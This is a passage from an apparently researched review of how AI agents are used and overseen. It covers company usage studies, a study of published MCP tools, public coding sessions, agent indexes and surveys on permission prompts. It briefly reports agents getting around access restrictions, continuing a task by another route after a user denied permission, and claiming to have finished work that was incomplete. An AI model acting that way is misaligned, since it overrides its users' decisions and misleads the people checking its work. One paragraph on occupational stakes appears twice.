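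The researchers estimated how long these tasks would take people rather than timing anyone. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, a blog post by the study's lead author, jeremyzyang, explains that they went through Computer's tool calls, picked out those that a person using Search would have had to do by hand, and estimated how long each would take. The 36 minutes match Computer's 26 minutes of work plus an assumed ten minutes of human oversight.

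This method can overstate the time saved when Computer works inefficiently. If Computer makes a chart badly, deletes it and makes it again, the estimate may include the time a person would need to make two charts. The finding that Computer saves time is fairly secure, since it would hold even if the human times were several times too long. The size of the saving is much less certain, and jeremyzyang describes the figures as approximate orders of magnitude.

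The matching also has a weakness, because people who send the same request to two products may have a reason for doing so. If many of them turned to Computer after finding Search's answer inadequate, the sample would contain unusually many tasks that suit Computer.

Computer paused for the user in 38% of sessions and asked for approval in 24.2%. Users stopped it in 3.7% of sessions, about the same as the 3.4% for Search. According to the blog post, this suggests that users largely trust Computer to finish. Computer sessions last almost 50 times as long as Search sessions, so users stopped Computer far less often per minute of work, but many may have gone to do something else. Interruption rates in Claude Code are ambiguous for the same reason.

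People used Computer for less familiar work, which may be the finding that matters most for consequences. About 23% of Computer queries included a kind of work that the same user had never attempted in Search, and Computer queries were more likely to fall outside the user's main occupation. According to the blog post, agents help people attempt work that takes a lot of effort to produce but is fairly easy to check. Anyone can check a web page by opening and trying it, but a person without training may not recognise a serious error in a contract or a tax return. In the matched sessions, users expressed dissatisfaction 55% less often per query with Computer than with Search, but the researchers inferred this from the tone of the user's next message, so it would not reflect mistakes that users noticed only later.

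### One label, very different consequences

The three studies measure topic, length, and time or money saved. None of these measures distinguishes actions that cause harm when they fail from actions that don't.

Account management, which made up 7.4% of Comet's agentic queries, may cover actions with very different consequences. Yang and colleagues use "Group my tabs by topic" as an example of this category, under managing settings and profiles. If the agent groups the tabs badly, the user can drag them back. Turning off two-step verification on an email account also changes a setting, so it would probably get the same label. If the agent does that by mistake, anyone with the password can read the mailbox and use it to reset the owner's other passwords.

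Other labels in the two usage studies are just as broad. The examples here are invented, but each fits its label:

| Label | Cheap if it goes wrong | Costly if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Managing files (Comet) | Renaming a folder | Deleting the only copy of a thesis |
| Deleting emails or unsubscribing (Comet) | Leaving a shop's mailing list | Permanently deleting messages needed in a lawsuit |
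| Environment configuration (Codex) | Setting up a test copy on a laptop | Changing the access keys of a live payment system |
| Message drafting (Codex) | Writing a reply for the user to read | Sending salary data to the wrong client |

The Codex study's label for environment configuration explicitly covers local, test and production systems, and its label for message drafting includes sending messages. With these definitions, even a perfectly accurate classifier would group an unsent draft with an email that a client has already read.

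The companies could fix much of this without collecting new data. The model that labels conversations could also label whether the agent changed a live system, whether anything reached another person, and whether the user could undo the action. Perplexity also knows which website the agent was using, and should score a changed setting on a bank's site differently from one on a music service. These labels would contain errors, but they would still be more useful than another division by topic for deciding where to add approval steps.

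Yang and colleagues recognise the gap, writing that high-stakes or irreversible tasks may need exceptionally reliable agents and more human supervision, but they leave the question to later research. Johnston and colleagues recommend that future studies track task complexity, running time, reuse of workflows, the number of agents running at once, and output. These would help measure the growth of agent use, but a company could track them all without knowing whether its agents were causing damage.

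### Who is in the data

Early users differ from later ones, though by less than Perplexity's figures suggest. Comet opened on 9 July 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month and some people from a waiting list, and to everyone on 2 October. The average user in the first group made nine times as many agentic queries as the average user in the last group, but the first group had 15 weeks to make them and the last had three. If everyone started as soon as they could, the first group made less than twice as many per week. In a survey of early users, the typical respondent was a man aged 35 or over who worked full-time in technology. Such users may notice a misbehaving agent sooner than most people, or they may give it riskier jobs.

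Usage data probably misses some of the most sensitive work because of people's privacy choices. The Codex task lengths come only from people who allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The Comet study left out people who had refused to let their data be used for training, along with all queries in private browsing mode. Someone who uses an agent to handle medical bills or a divorce is more likely to be excluded than someone who uses it to find a video. These exclusions partly explain the low shares for sensitive tasks.

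Google's usage data doesn't fill these gaps. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) classifies about 15 million interactions with Google's AI products, but leaves out agentic coding and Antigravity, Google's platform for building software with agents. Antigravity had more than 2.4 million weekly users in July 2026, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

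### Figures from the companies that sell the agents

OpenAI and Perplexity employ or pay nearly all the people who produced these figures. OpenAI staff wrote the Codex study with academics working for the company, two of them as paid contractors. Five of the Comet study's six authors worked for Perplexity, and the other, Jeremy Yang, was at Harvard.

*Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, says the later comparison with Search matched requests soundly, but points out that matching cannot remove the authors' interest in the result.

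That interest matters more for estimates of time saved or task length than for counts of users and tokens. The counts leave little room for judgement, and some are unflattering. A company intent only on promotion would not have stressed that fewer than 1% of its individual customers used its agent. The estimates depend on many assumptions, such as how long a person would take to make a chart, and a researcher can make each one honestly and still favour the employer's product.

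The companies are more likely to have presented their data selectively than to have published false data. OpenAI reports that the number of individual Codex users who aren't developers grew 137-fold from August 2025, which means little without the starting number. OpenAI also says in its summary that more than 70% of "users" asked for a task of over an hour, but the figure covers only individual customers who shared their data. Perplexity's growth charts omit the numbers of users and queries, so outsiders can't calculate a number of trades from the 0.18% of queries about trading shares.

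The companies also choose which questions to ask. They have more commercial reason to measure adoption and savings than to publish how often their agents delete the wrong file or buy the wrong ticket. Outside researchers can't count those errors themselves because the companies hold the records.

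## What can be seen from outside the AI companies

Researchers who can't get company logs have to rely on public material, such as the tools developers publish for agents, the coding-agent sessions some programmers post, and companies' descriptions of their products. In the largest study of such material, Stein, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools that developers published on MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026. The study covers tools for agents from many companies and didn't need any company's permission, but it provides much better evidence of what agents could do than of what they did.

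### How the tool study worked

An MCP server is a small program that offers agents a set of related tools. A calendar server, for example, might have one tool for reading appointments and another for creating them. Developers usually publish the program with a README, a text file that explains what it does. Stein got from these files to estimates of use in five steps:

1. Stein searched GitHub, the main website for sharing code, for projects that mention "mcp server", and added servers from Smithery, an online registry. This gave 73,338 candidates.
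2. Stein removed duplicates and projects that no GitHub user had starred, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reject entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers.
3. Claude listed the tools in each README and labelled each one as perception, reasoning or action. It also labelled each server as narrow-purpose, if it gives access to a restricted environment such as one payment service, or general-purpose, if it opens up the whole web or a whole computer.
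4. Claude matched each tool to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The database has 18,796 tasks, too many for one request, so Claude first chose one of 12 broad areas of work, then a group of tasks within that area, then a single task.
5. Stein looked up how often people had downloaded the servers from NPM and PyPI, two registries from which programmers install software, and used downloads as a stand-in for use.

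The method can reveal new uses early. A Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built a calendar tool into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did.

The dates of the tools are less exact, because Stein read the README of each older server only once, in October 2025, and dated each tool by when its server first appeared. A tool added in September to a January server would therefore count as a January tool. The early totals are probably a little too high, so the number of tools may have grown faster than the reported rise from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026.

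### How often people agreed with the labels

To check Claude's labels, Stein recruited 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning. Each labelled 100 servers or tools without seeing Claude's answers. This is a harder test than asking people whether an AI model's label is acceptable, as some earlier studies did. Stein also reports Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

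| Label | Applied to | Agreement with Claude | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | Tools | 81% | 0.7 |
| Area of work (12 options) | Tools | 74% | 0.57 |
| Area of work (12 options) | Servers | 78% | 0.32 |
| How independently an agent can pay | Servers | 83% | 0.42 |
| Narrow-purpose or general-purpose | Servers | 72% | 0.3 |

The distinction between perception, reasoning and action is the most reliable. The distinction between narrow and general is much less reliable, because with only two options a person who guessed would match Claude about half the time. Matching is even less reliable below the 12 broad areas of work, where Claude and GPT-5 agreed on less than 70% of the finer categories. Stein mostly reports results for the broad areas.

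### What developers publish and what people install

Software and other IT work accounts for 67% of the published tools and 90% of the server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of the tools and 5% of the downloads.

Developers have published more tools for reading data than for changing things, but people increasingly install the second kind. These action tools make up 36% of published tools, and their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, largely because people installed more servers that let an agent control a browser or a computer. General-purpose servers rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads included action tools.

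The registries count downloads of whole servers, so Stein calculates these shares on the crude assumption that each download is one use of every tool on the server. If one person installs a browser server with 20 tools for clicking and typing, and another installs a search server with a single tool, action tools make up 95% of "use", even if only the second person ever uses their server. Part of the rise to 65% may therefore reflect how many tools the popular servers contain.

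A few servers also account for much of the total, with 13 making up 79% of downloads on NPM and 13 making up 43% on PyPI. If Claude mislabelled one of the biggest, the overall figure could shift noticeably, and a check of 100 random servers would probably miss the error. Someone could find and correct such errors with little effort by reading the documentation of those 26 or so servers by hand.

When Stein repeated the analysis for servers published by registered companies such as PayPal and Google, the action share rose even more, from 21% to 71%. This is some evidence that hobby projects didn't cause the trend, but it isn't an independent check, because company servers make up 58% of all the downloads.

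Download counts, even accurate ones, don't measure how often agents call a server's tools. A download typically happens when someone adds a server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine. A company that sets up a new machine every hour could produce 24 downloads a day without an agent ever calling the tools. A single download to a laptop could lead to thousands of calls. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

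Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to a registry, so most have no download data. The counts also leave out servers that run on someone else's computers and the ready-made connectors in chatbots, which office workers probably use more than programmers do. IT tools account for about 80% of uses on Smithery, which records some of this remote use, compared with 90% of downloads.

Downloads are even weaker evidence of where agents are used. About half of the PyPI downloads of servers with action tools came from the United States, but Stein inferred this from IP addresses, which show the location of the machine that made the download. If a company in Lagos runs its agents on rented machines in Virginia, its downloads count as American.

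Agents are also helping to write the tools. Stein looked for traces that coding agents leave in a project's history, such as a line crediting Claude Code as co-author. The share of new servers with such traces in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true shares are probably higher, since the method misses AI help that leaves no trace. Among 197 projects, a commercial detector classified 85 READMEs as AI-written, and Stein's method flagged only 24 of those. But some of the increase may come from developers switching from chatbots, which leave no traces, to agents that do.

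### Payment tools

The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein tracked these servers with the Bank of England, partly because many move cryptocurrency, which is hard to recover after a mistaken transfer.

Payment servers grew about 34-fold while the total number of tools grew 36-fold, so developers seem to have been building more of everything, including payment tools. It is unclear how many of the 1,578 payment servers can move money. Stein describes them in one place as able to execute payments and in another as having any tools for payments, and the labelling scale includes a level for servers that only display invoices or past transactions.

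For a central bank, the change in absolute numbers may matter more than the growth rate. There are over a thousand public ways for an agent to handle payments, which is a good reason to ask banks and payment companies what they are seeing. This count can't show how much money agents have moved or whether anyone approved the transfers.

### Borrowing stakes from occupations

Most usage studies don't cover consequences, but Stein tried to measure them. O*NET's survey of workers about their jobs includes a question on how their decisions usually affect other people, or their employer's image, reputation or finances. Stein took each occupation's average answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, and applied it to the tools that Claude had matched to that occupation's tasks. Scores below 50 count as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium, and above 75 as high.

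Stein found that most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. The main exception is finance, where high-stakes occupations have more action tools than the overall pattern would predict. There are also some tools for managing medication, filing taxes and steering drones.

The finance result is useful because it draws attention to a field where mistakes can be expensive, and finding it didn't require reading any private records. The finding about medium stakes is less informative than it looks. Two-thirds of the tools are for software and IT, and IT jobs tend to have medium scores, so the finding mostly reflects how much software work agents do.

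An occupation's score is a poor measure of an action's consequence because every job mixes trivial and serious actions. A systems administrator renames test folders and also deletes live databases, and both actions get the same score. Agents have already deleted live databases by mistake, yet this work would score as medium-stakes. The score can also overstate the stakes. Stein points out that tools for high-stakes occupations usually support the less serious parts of the job, so medical tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

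Some of the resulting rankings are hard to defend. In Stein's examples, a server that grades students in bulk counts as low-stakes, while one that creates Word documents counts as medium-stakes. Yet a wrong grade can keep a student out of university, which is much worse than the ten minutes someone usually loses to a badly formatted document.

General-purpose tools cause the biggest problem, because a single score hides how widely their consequences vary. A tool that clicks on web pages most naturally matches an IT task, but an agent can use it to read the news or to empty a bank account. These tools account for nearly half of downloads, and their consequences vary more than those of any other kind of tool.

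The task matching itself adds error. Stein needs the occupation to look up a score, and the occupation comes from the most detailed level of the matching, where the labels are least reliable. Stein calls the absolute scores "meaningless and imprecise" and leaves them off the chart, but still uses fixed cut-offs of 50 and 75 to sort tools into levels.

O*NET also rates jobs on "Consequence of Error", which may suit this purpose better than the item Stein used because it sounds closer to what a supervisor of agents needs to know. But switching items would not solve the main problem, because O*NET rates whole occupations (911 of them, according to its *Work Context*), so every task within a job would still share one score. Stein suggests that future studies classify actions by how long their effects last and whether anyone can reverse them, which would be a much better basis.

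But using that item instead of Stein's would not solve the main problem. O*NET's *Work Context* lists ratings for 911 occupations, so every task within a job would still share one score. Stein suggests that future studies classify actions by how long their effects last and whether anyone can reverse them, which would be much better.

### Why software's share runs from 30% to 92%

Stein also lined up the results of earlier usage studies by converting their categories to standard US occupational groups. The agent studies disagree widely about the share of computer and mathematical work, the group that includes programming:

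| Platform | What the study counted | Computer and mathematical share |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Comet browser | Queries | 30.4% |
| Claude API | Usage records | 51.7% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models | Tokens | 58.0% |
| Public MCP tools | Published tools | 65.8% |
| Public MCP tools | Downloads | 92.0% |

The last two rows come from the same dataset. Counting downloads instead of tools raises the share by 26 percentage points, about as much as the gap between Comet and OpenRouter.

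The platforms also have different users. Comet is a consumer browser, while programmers are the main users of the Claude API, OpenRouter and the package registries. OpenRouter's figure counts tokens, which gives extra weight to coding.

The 30.4% figure for Comet is probably the share of queries sent by people in computing jobs, not the share about programming, because it comes from data on career groups. It would include a programmer's request to book a flight. When Yang and colleagues sorted Comet's agentic queries by topic, programming made up under 4%.

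None of these numbers is software's true share of all agent work, but in all of them software is the largest single use wherever programmers are the main customers. A quoted share should come with its platform and unit, because a reader who sees only "92%" could conclude that agents are rarely used for other work, while Comet's data includes hundreds of thousands of other tasks.

### Coding sessions that developers make public

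Unlike tool registries, published sessions can show which tools an agent calls. SWE-chat, the Stanford dataset of almost 18,000 coding sessions, comes from programmers who use Entire.io, a free program that records their sessions and links each one to the code they save. Baumann and colleagues automatically collect the records these programmers post on GitHub, where the licence allows it, and remove personal details and passwords.

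The MCP study misses most of the kind of work agents did in these sessions. Only 1.4% of nearly two million tool calls went to MCP tools that users had installed. Shell commands made up more than 45%, and most of the rest went to built-in tools for reading, searching and editing files. Coding agents may be unusual, since a shell already lets them do most of what programmers want. An agent that works with customer records or calendars probably relies more on MCP. Still, software is Stein's largest category, and it seems to be the one where installed tools account for the smallest share of what agents do.

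Programmers saved at least some code in the SWE-chat sessions, and Baumann and colleagues can tell which lines the agent wrote. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code. In 25%, the human wrote all of it and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code grew from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Company studies of Claude Code generally end when the session ends, so SWE-chat's record of saved code is an advantage, although it can't show whether anyone ran the code or what happened when they did.

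The sample probably makes agents look better than they are, because a session never reaches GitHub if the programmer gives up and saves nothing. An AI model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to 51 if 30% of all sessions had been abandoned and deserved a zero, but nobody knows how many sessions are abandoned.

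The 589 programmers in the data are also early users of a new tool who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions came from Entire.io's own project. Between the first release in April and the second in September, the number of projects rose from 205 to 707, and the share of agent-written code that users kept rose from 44% to 59%. Agents may have improved, or the people who joined later may have had easier tasks.

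Because the records are public, other researchers can recheck the labels or combine the records with other data. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 sessions from the first months of SWE-chat with 14,789 that programmers exported with SpecStory, another recording tool. The combined data covers a wider range of projects, but not the private code of banks or hospitals, where a mistake could matter most.

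### What companies disclose about their products

Researchers can also study products instead of users. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) was the first public database of deployed agents. Stein reports that about three-quarters of its 67 systems specialised in software engineering or computer use. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, covers 30 widely used general-purpose agents in more depth. It records 45 fields of information about each, drawn from public documents and corrections from the companies.

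The 2025 edition is most useful for comparing how much control different products give their users. Browser agents tend to be at the top two of Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, where the user only approves or watches. The edition reports that people using Comet or Browser Use could not easily step in once a task had started. On business platforms, people are closely involved in designing an agent, but the finished agent may start work whenever an email arrives, with nobody present.

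Companies documented a way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30 products. Four others work autonomously and have no documented way to stop them. It may still be possible to stop these four, because the researchers read documentation and didn't test the products. They marked a field "none found" when they saw no information and "none" when they could confirm that a feature was absent.

The same caution applies to their best-known result, that 135 of the 240 fields on safety were empty, because a company may run thorough tests without publishing the results. But a customer choosing an agent can't tell such a company from one that neglected testing. Only four of the 30 products had a published safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four companies responded with substantial comments.

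The entries also age quickly. They describe products as of 31 December 2025, before Claude Code's default changed.

Websites could in principle count the agents that visit them and record what they do there, including purchases and changed settings. Little such evidence exists because most agents are hard to identify. Only seven of the 30 agents publish the details a website would need to recognise them reliably, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. If more agents signed their requests, banks and shops could measure agents' effects without relying on the companies that built them.

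### Outside researchers working with company data

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of Claude usage, which it believes no AI company had done before. Each group wrote questions, and Claude answered them for roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May through Anthropic Insights, the company's tool for studying conversations without people reading them.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a paper from Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, examines how people work with Claude. Of the conversations that Claude could assess, 56% involved consequential work, especially in legal, financial and other advisory fields. People led the work in 72% of conversations. Friction was common, but it often helped people clarify what they wanted.

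The Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude and how those feelings relate to Claude's behaviour. In its early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. These are correlations, so friendly users may have prompted the warmth. The lab also found that people's feelings during conversations followed much the same patterns as in a separate study of web browsing.

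METR asked how much time coding agents save. Its approach resembles that of METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which divides the estimated time a task would take without AI by the estimated time with it. A task that would take six hours alone and two with an agent has a factor of three. Claude estimates the time without AI. METR compared such estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated, but the estimates could still all be too high, which would inflate the savings. METR's early results suggest that newer models save more time, but its analysis is unfinished.

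Only METR's study is about agents, because the other two used chat conversations from Claude.ai. None of the groups asked how often an agent's action caused damage. So the pilot has widened the range of questions asked about Claude more than it has added to the evidence on what agents' actions lead to.

Anthropic chose the three groups, partly because it already knew them. It also paid for the analysis and ran it on its own servers. The researchers saw no conversations, only totals and descriptions of clusters, after Anthropic staff had reviewed every cluster. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team made the final decision on what to share.

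The contracts let the researchers publish their own conclusions, including ones that embarrass Anthropic. The company could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, details that might help people break its rules, and accuracy. Accuracy is the broadest of these grounds, but Anthropic says the only accuracy corrections it requested were to descriptions of the method. Anyone can download the data the researchers received.

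The researchers were less able to check whether the findings were right, because they couldn't read the records behind a doubtful label. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

Anthropic also removed or edited a small part of the results, mainly descriptions of how people had got around its safeguards. The affected clusters covered 4.3% of conversations in the Stanford study, 3.9% in the Oxford study and 3.0% in METR's. Withholding instructions for misuse is reasonable, and gaps of this size would hardly change a finding such as the 72%. They matter more for research on rare and serious misuse, because the affected clusters are likely to include some of the most relevant cases.

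## Surveys and interviews with people who build and use agents

Logs record what an agent did and which button its user pressed, but not why. If a shop owner lets an agent answer mail but refuses to connect it to the bank account, the refusal does not appear in the agent's log, even though it may prevent more harm than any permission prompt. The log also doesn't show that a bookkeeper rereads the agent's invoices on Fridays, or that a company lets only engineers change live systems. Researchers have to ask people about such things, and the answers depend on who replies, how they understand the question and what they are willing to admit.

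### What builders report about deployed agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover the 86 responses about agents in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, and some were in a second part that people could decline, so the figures are based on fewer responses.

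| Finding about deployed agents | Share | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Used in technology | 48% | 69 |
| Used in finance and banking | 44% | 69 |
| Used in corporate services | 42% | 69 |
| Mainly serve people, not other software | 92.5% | 67 |
| Can run at most ten steps before needing user input | 68% | 60 |
| Can run at most four steps | 47% | 60 |
| Human checks are among the evaluation methods | 74% | 31 |
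| Retrieve confidential or sensitive data | 69% | 29 |

One agent could belong to several domains. Finance is far more prominent here than in Anthropic's API data, where it accounted for 4% of tool calls. Both figures can be right, because Pan and colleagues count a bank's agent once, however many calls it makes. Recruitment may also have raised finance's share, since Pan and colleagues expect that respondents came disproportionately from their own professional networks, and several of them work at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank.

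The 68% figure represents about 41 agents. Even if the 60 responses were a random sample, the true share could be between about 56% and 79%. The question was also about user input, which need not be an approval. A support agent that looks up two web pages, replies and waits for the customer's next question would count toward the 68%, even if nobody checked its work. A step can be a search or a payment, so a ten-step limit restricts how long an agent runs alone more than how much damage it can do.

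The 74% figure is similarly broad. It covers both experts who review an agent's output and testers who try to make the agent fail, so it doesn't mean that a person approves what three-quarters of agents do.

The interviews are more informative about consequences because teams explained why they set limits on their agents. Many teams had no quick, automatic way to check whether an agent was right. For example, mistakes by an AI agent handling insurance might be discovered only after a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment. Teams often released agents to their own employees first, since errors there did less harm and colleagues could step in.

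Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses faults in live systems and proposes fixes, which engineers then carry out. Its tool calls would look harmless in a log because the engineers take the consequential action. An agent with read-only access can still disclose confidential data, which most of the agents in the survey handled. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but found that the agent could get around those restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

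Agents could run for more steps when Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems in their analysis. They conclude that teams deliberately restrict autonomy before release. The interviews support this, but the survey didn't follow individual agents over time, so some of the difference may exist because highly autonomous prototypes never reach customers. The limits may also have loosened since 2025, as models have improved a great deal.

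### How practitioners decide what to allow

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of how people respond to permission prompts. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, turned the recurring themes into a questionnaire, and analysed 115 responses. The survey skipped the questions about permissions for eight people who said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, leaving 107 who answered them. This may have excluded some of the people who supervise least, since someone who turns prompts off at the start may never see one.

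People combined several kinds of oversight. About 69% interrupted or redirected agents during the work, 52% checked the result at the end, and 51% set limits in advance. Forty percent let agents run with little active monitoring at least some of the time.

Risk had the clearest effect on how closely people watched agents. About 70% paid more attention when a task was important or risky, and 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Several interviewees also reviewed complex tasks more carefully. Anthropic's API data shows less human involvement in complex tasks, which seems to conflict with this, but those records wouldn't include reviews done after the agent had finished.

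Trust and time pressure made people less attentive. About 32% of respondents supervised an agent less closely once it had performed reliably several times, and 34% had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would read nothing, test whether it ran, and ship it. These habits are risky because trust and deadlines don't make an action easier to undo. An agent's success at tidying 50 test folders is little evidence of how it will handle a live database.

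About 62% of respondents would never let an agent access sensitive data, 59% would never let it access email or other personal information, and 56% would never give it root access (full control of a machine). Only 23% ruled out deletion altogether, although 69% were less likely to allow it than other actions. One interviewee preferred to do any justified deletion by hand.

The same interviewee denied several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. A log would show the denied requests, but not whether the interviewee had objected to one command or to the whole approach.

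### Careful about code, less careful about actions

People who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without checking them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about both in August and September 2026 (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, a difference that could be due to chance.

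The seven kinds included reading passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% often approved without close review. This is hard to reconcile with the other survey, in which 62% said they would never allow access to sensitive data. The two surveys asked different people, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but people may not keep to a limit they state in general when they are busy and have many prompts to answer.

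Working on dangerous systems didn't seem to make developers more careful. The 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than the other developers did. Wu and colleagues point out that some of these approvals may have been for familiar, low-risk commands. But developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't report using more safeguards.

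The amount of autonomy depended much more on the developer than on the type of work. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for about 2%.

### How much work people hand over

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a February and March survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists. Of these, 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Adoption ranged from 39% of economists to 4% of education researchers.

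The gap between 81% and 20% is partly due to how the questions were worded. The 81% said they had used generative AI for research at least once, while the 20% said they used a coding assistant in the command line more than once a week. Someone who tried Claude Code twice, or who used an agent only through a desktop app, would count in the first group but not the second.

The survey invitation offered access to paid Claude accounts. Anthropic expects that this attracted people who already used AI more than their colleagues did. It may also have put off some heavy users who already paid for an account. The survey is good evidence that still only a minority of these researchers regularly used coding agents in early 2026, but not of the exact share in any discipline.

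For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. They tended to delegate work that was easy to check, low-stakes or boring, and to keep design decisions for themselves.

The engineers' logs seem to show more delegation than they report. Between February and August 2025, the average longest run of tool calls without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 per Claude Code transcript, and the average number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. But an engineer who lets an agent make 21 calls in a row and then reads every line it changed may reasonably say that the task wasn't fully delegated.

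Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind these results, doesn't define "fully delegate", so some engineers may have taken it to mean no checking and others light checking. The lowest answer option was 0–20%, so people who would hand over nothing would have chosen the same answer as those who would hand over a fifth of their work.

The numbers are much higher when people are asked how much of their work AI could do, which is different from how much they would leave it to do unchecked. In a later Anthropic survey of about 9,700 Claude users, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, 33% thought AI could handle 30–60% of their tasks, 14% thought 60–90%, and about 4% thought it could do their whole job. The headline overstates this, because some people in the 30–60% band presumably meant less than half. The share who meant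 half or more could be anywhere from 18% to 51%.

### Why answers and logs disagree

Survey results depend on who takes part and what they mean by delegation, and answers can also be wrong because people forget. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025) compared how often Microsoft product managers said they used AI with their logged queries, and found a correlation of only 0.37. The mismatch could also arise because the survey asked about all generative AI tools, while the logs covered only Microsoft 365 Copilot. People may also fail to notice gradual changes. *Evolving with AI* (2026) found that developers who used AI typed and deleted much more over time than those who didn't, while survey answers suggested smaller changes.

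People also want to look good, and what looks good depends on the workplace. One Microsoft manager complained that colleagues publicised trivial uses of AI to appear relevant, which would inflate reported use. Where carefulness is admired, the same wish leads people to overstate how much they check. Anthropic's internal survey asked for respondents' names, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. They may also have understated how much of its work they left unchecked.

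In the permission survey, about 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully, which shows how much wording can matter even within one questionnaire. Both answers are consistent with the 93% approval rate that Salerno and colleagues cite for Claude Code, since most requests may be harmless. But if people tend to exaggerate how careful they are, the 48% is more likely to be too high than too low, and admissions of carelessness deserve more weight than claims of diligence. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than 34% of their respondents had become less careful over time.

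Some survey responses come from bots or language models. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. Five of the removed respondents had identified themselves as bots or language models, and another gave an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". The strictest filter removed 251 submissions that took less than 13 minutes to complete, and may have excluded some honest respondents.

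### What surveys add about consequences

Surveys can reveal checks that happen outside the agent's software. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half of the developers required extra human review for high-risk changes, and 21% had another developer review the agent's code. Such checks may happen days later in a different system, so many of them would not appear in Anthropic's API records.

Watching people work can reveal checks they might not think to mention. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers using agents on their own projects, in sessions of about 40 minutes. The developers' supervision included waiting for the agent, reviewing its work and fixing things by hand. Manual fixes matter for measuring harm because an agent's log may look like a success even when a developer had to repair its mistake.

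People can review an agent's work without catching its mistakes. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. None of these surveys measured how many dangerous actions reviewers missed. Measuring that requires an experiment in which the researchers already know the mistakes.

Surveys are also a poor way to estimate how often agents go wrong. In the same survey, 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. This figure doesn't measure the share of tasks where that happened, because someone who saw it in two of ten tasks and someone who saw it in ten of a thousand might both answer "often". People also can't report mistakes they never noticed, or harm to strangers they never heard about. For example, the customer who made a wasted trip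 to the shop on Saturday may never tell the owner.

Rare disasters are even harder to measure with surveys. If none of 203 randomly chosen developers had ever had an agent delete a live database, the rule of three implies that it could still have happened to up to about 1.5% of developers, or 15,000 in a population of a million. Researchers could learn more about consequences by asking each person what one recent agent action changed, who checked it, and whether anyone had to undo it. With the person's consent, they could then compare the answers with the log.

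## Experiments on agents and on the people who supervise them

A log can show that a person approved an agent's action, but not whether that person would have refused a dangerous one. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code, for example, could come from careful or careless reviewers. Researchers can tell them apart by planting a request they already know should be refused because it is dangerous, and counting how many reviewers refuse it.

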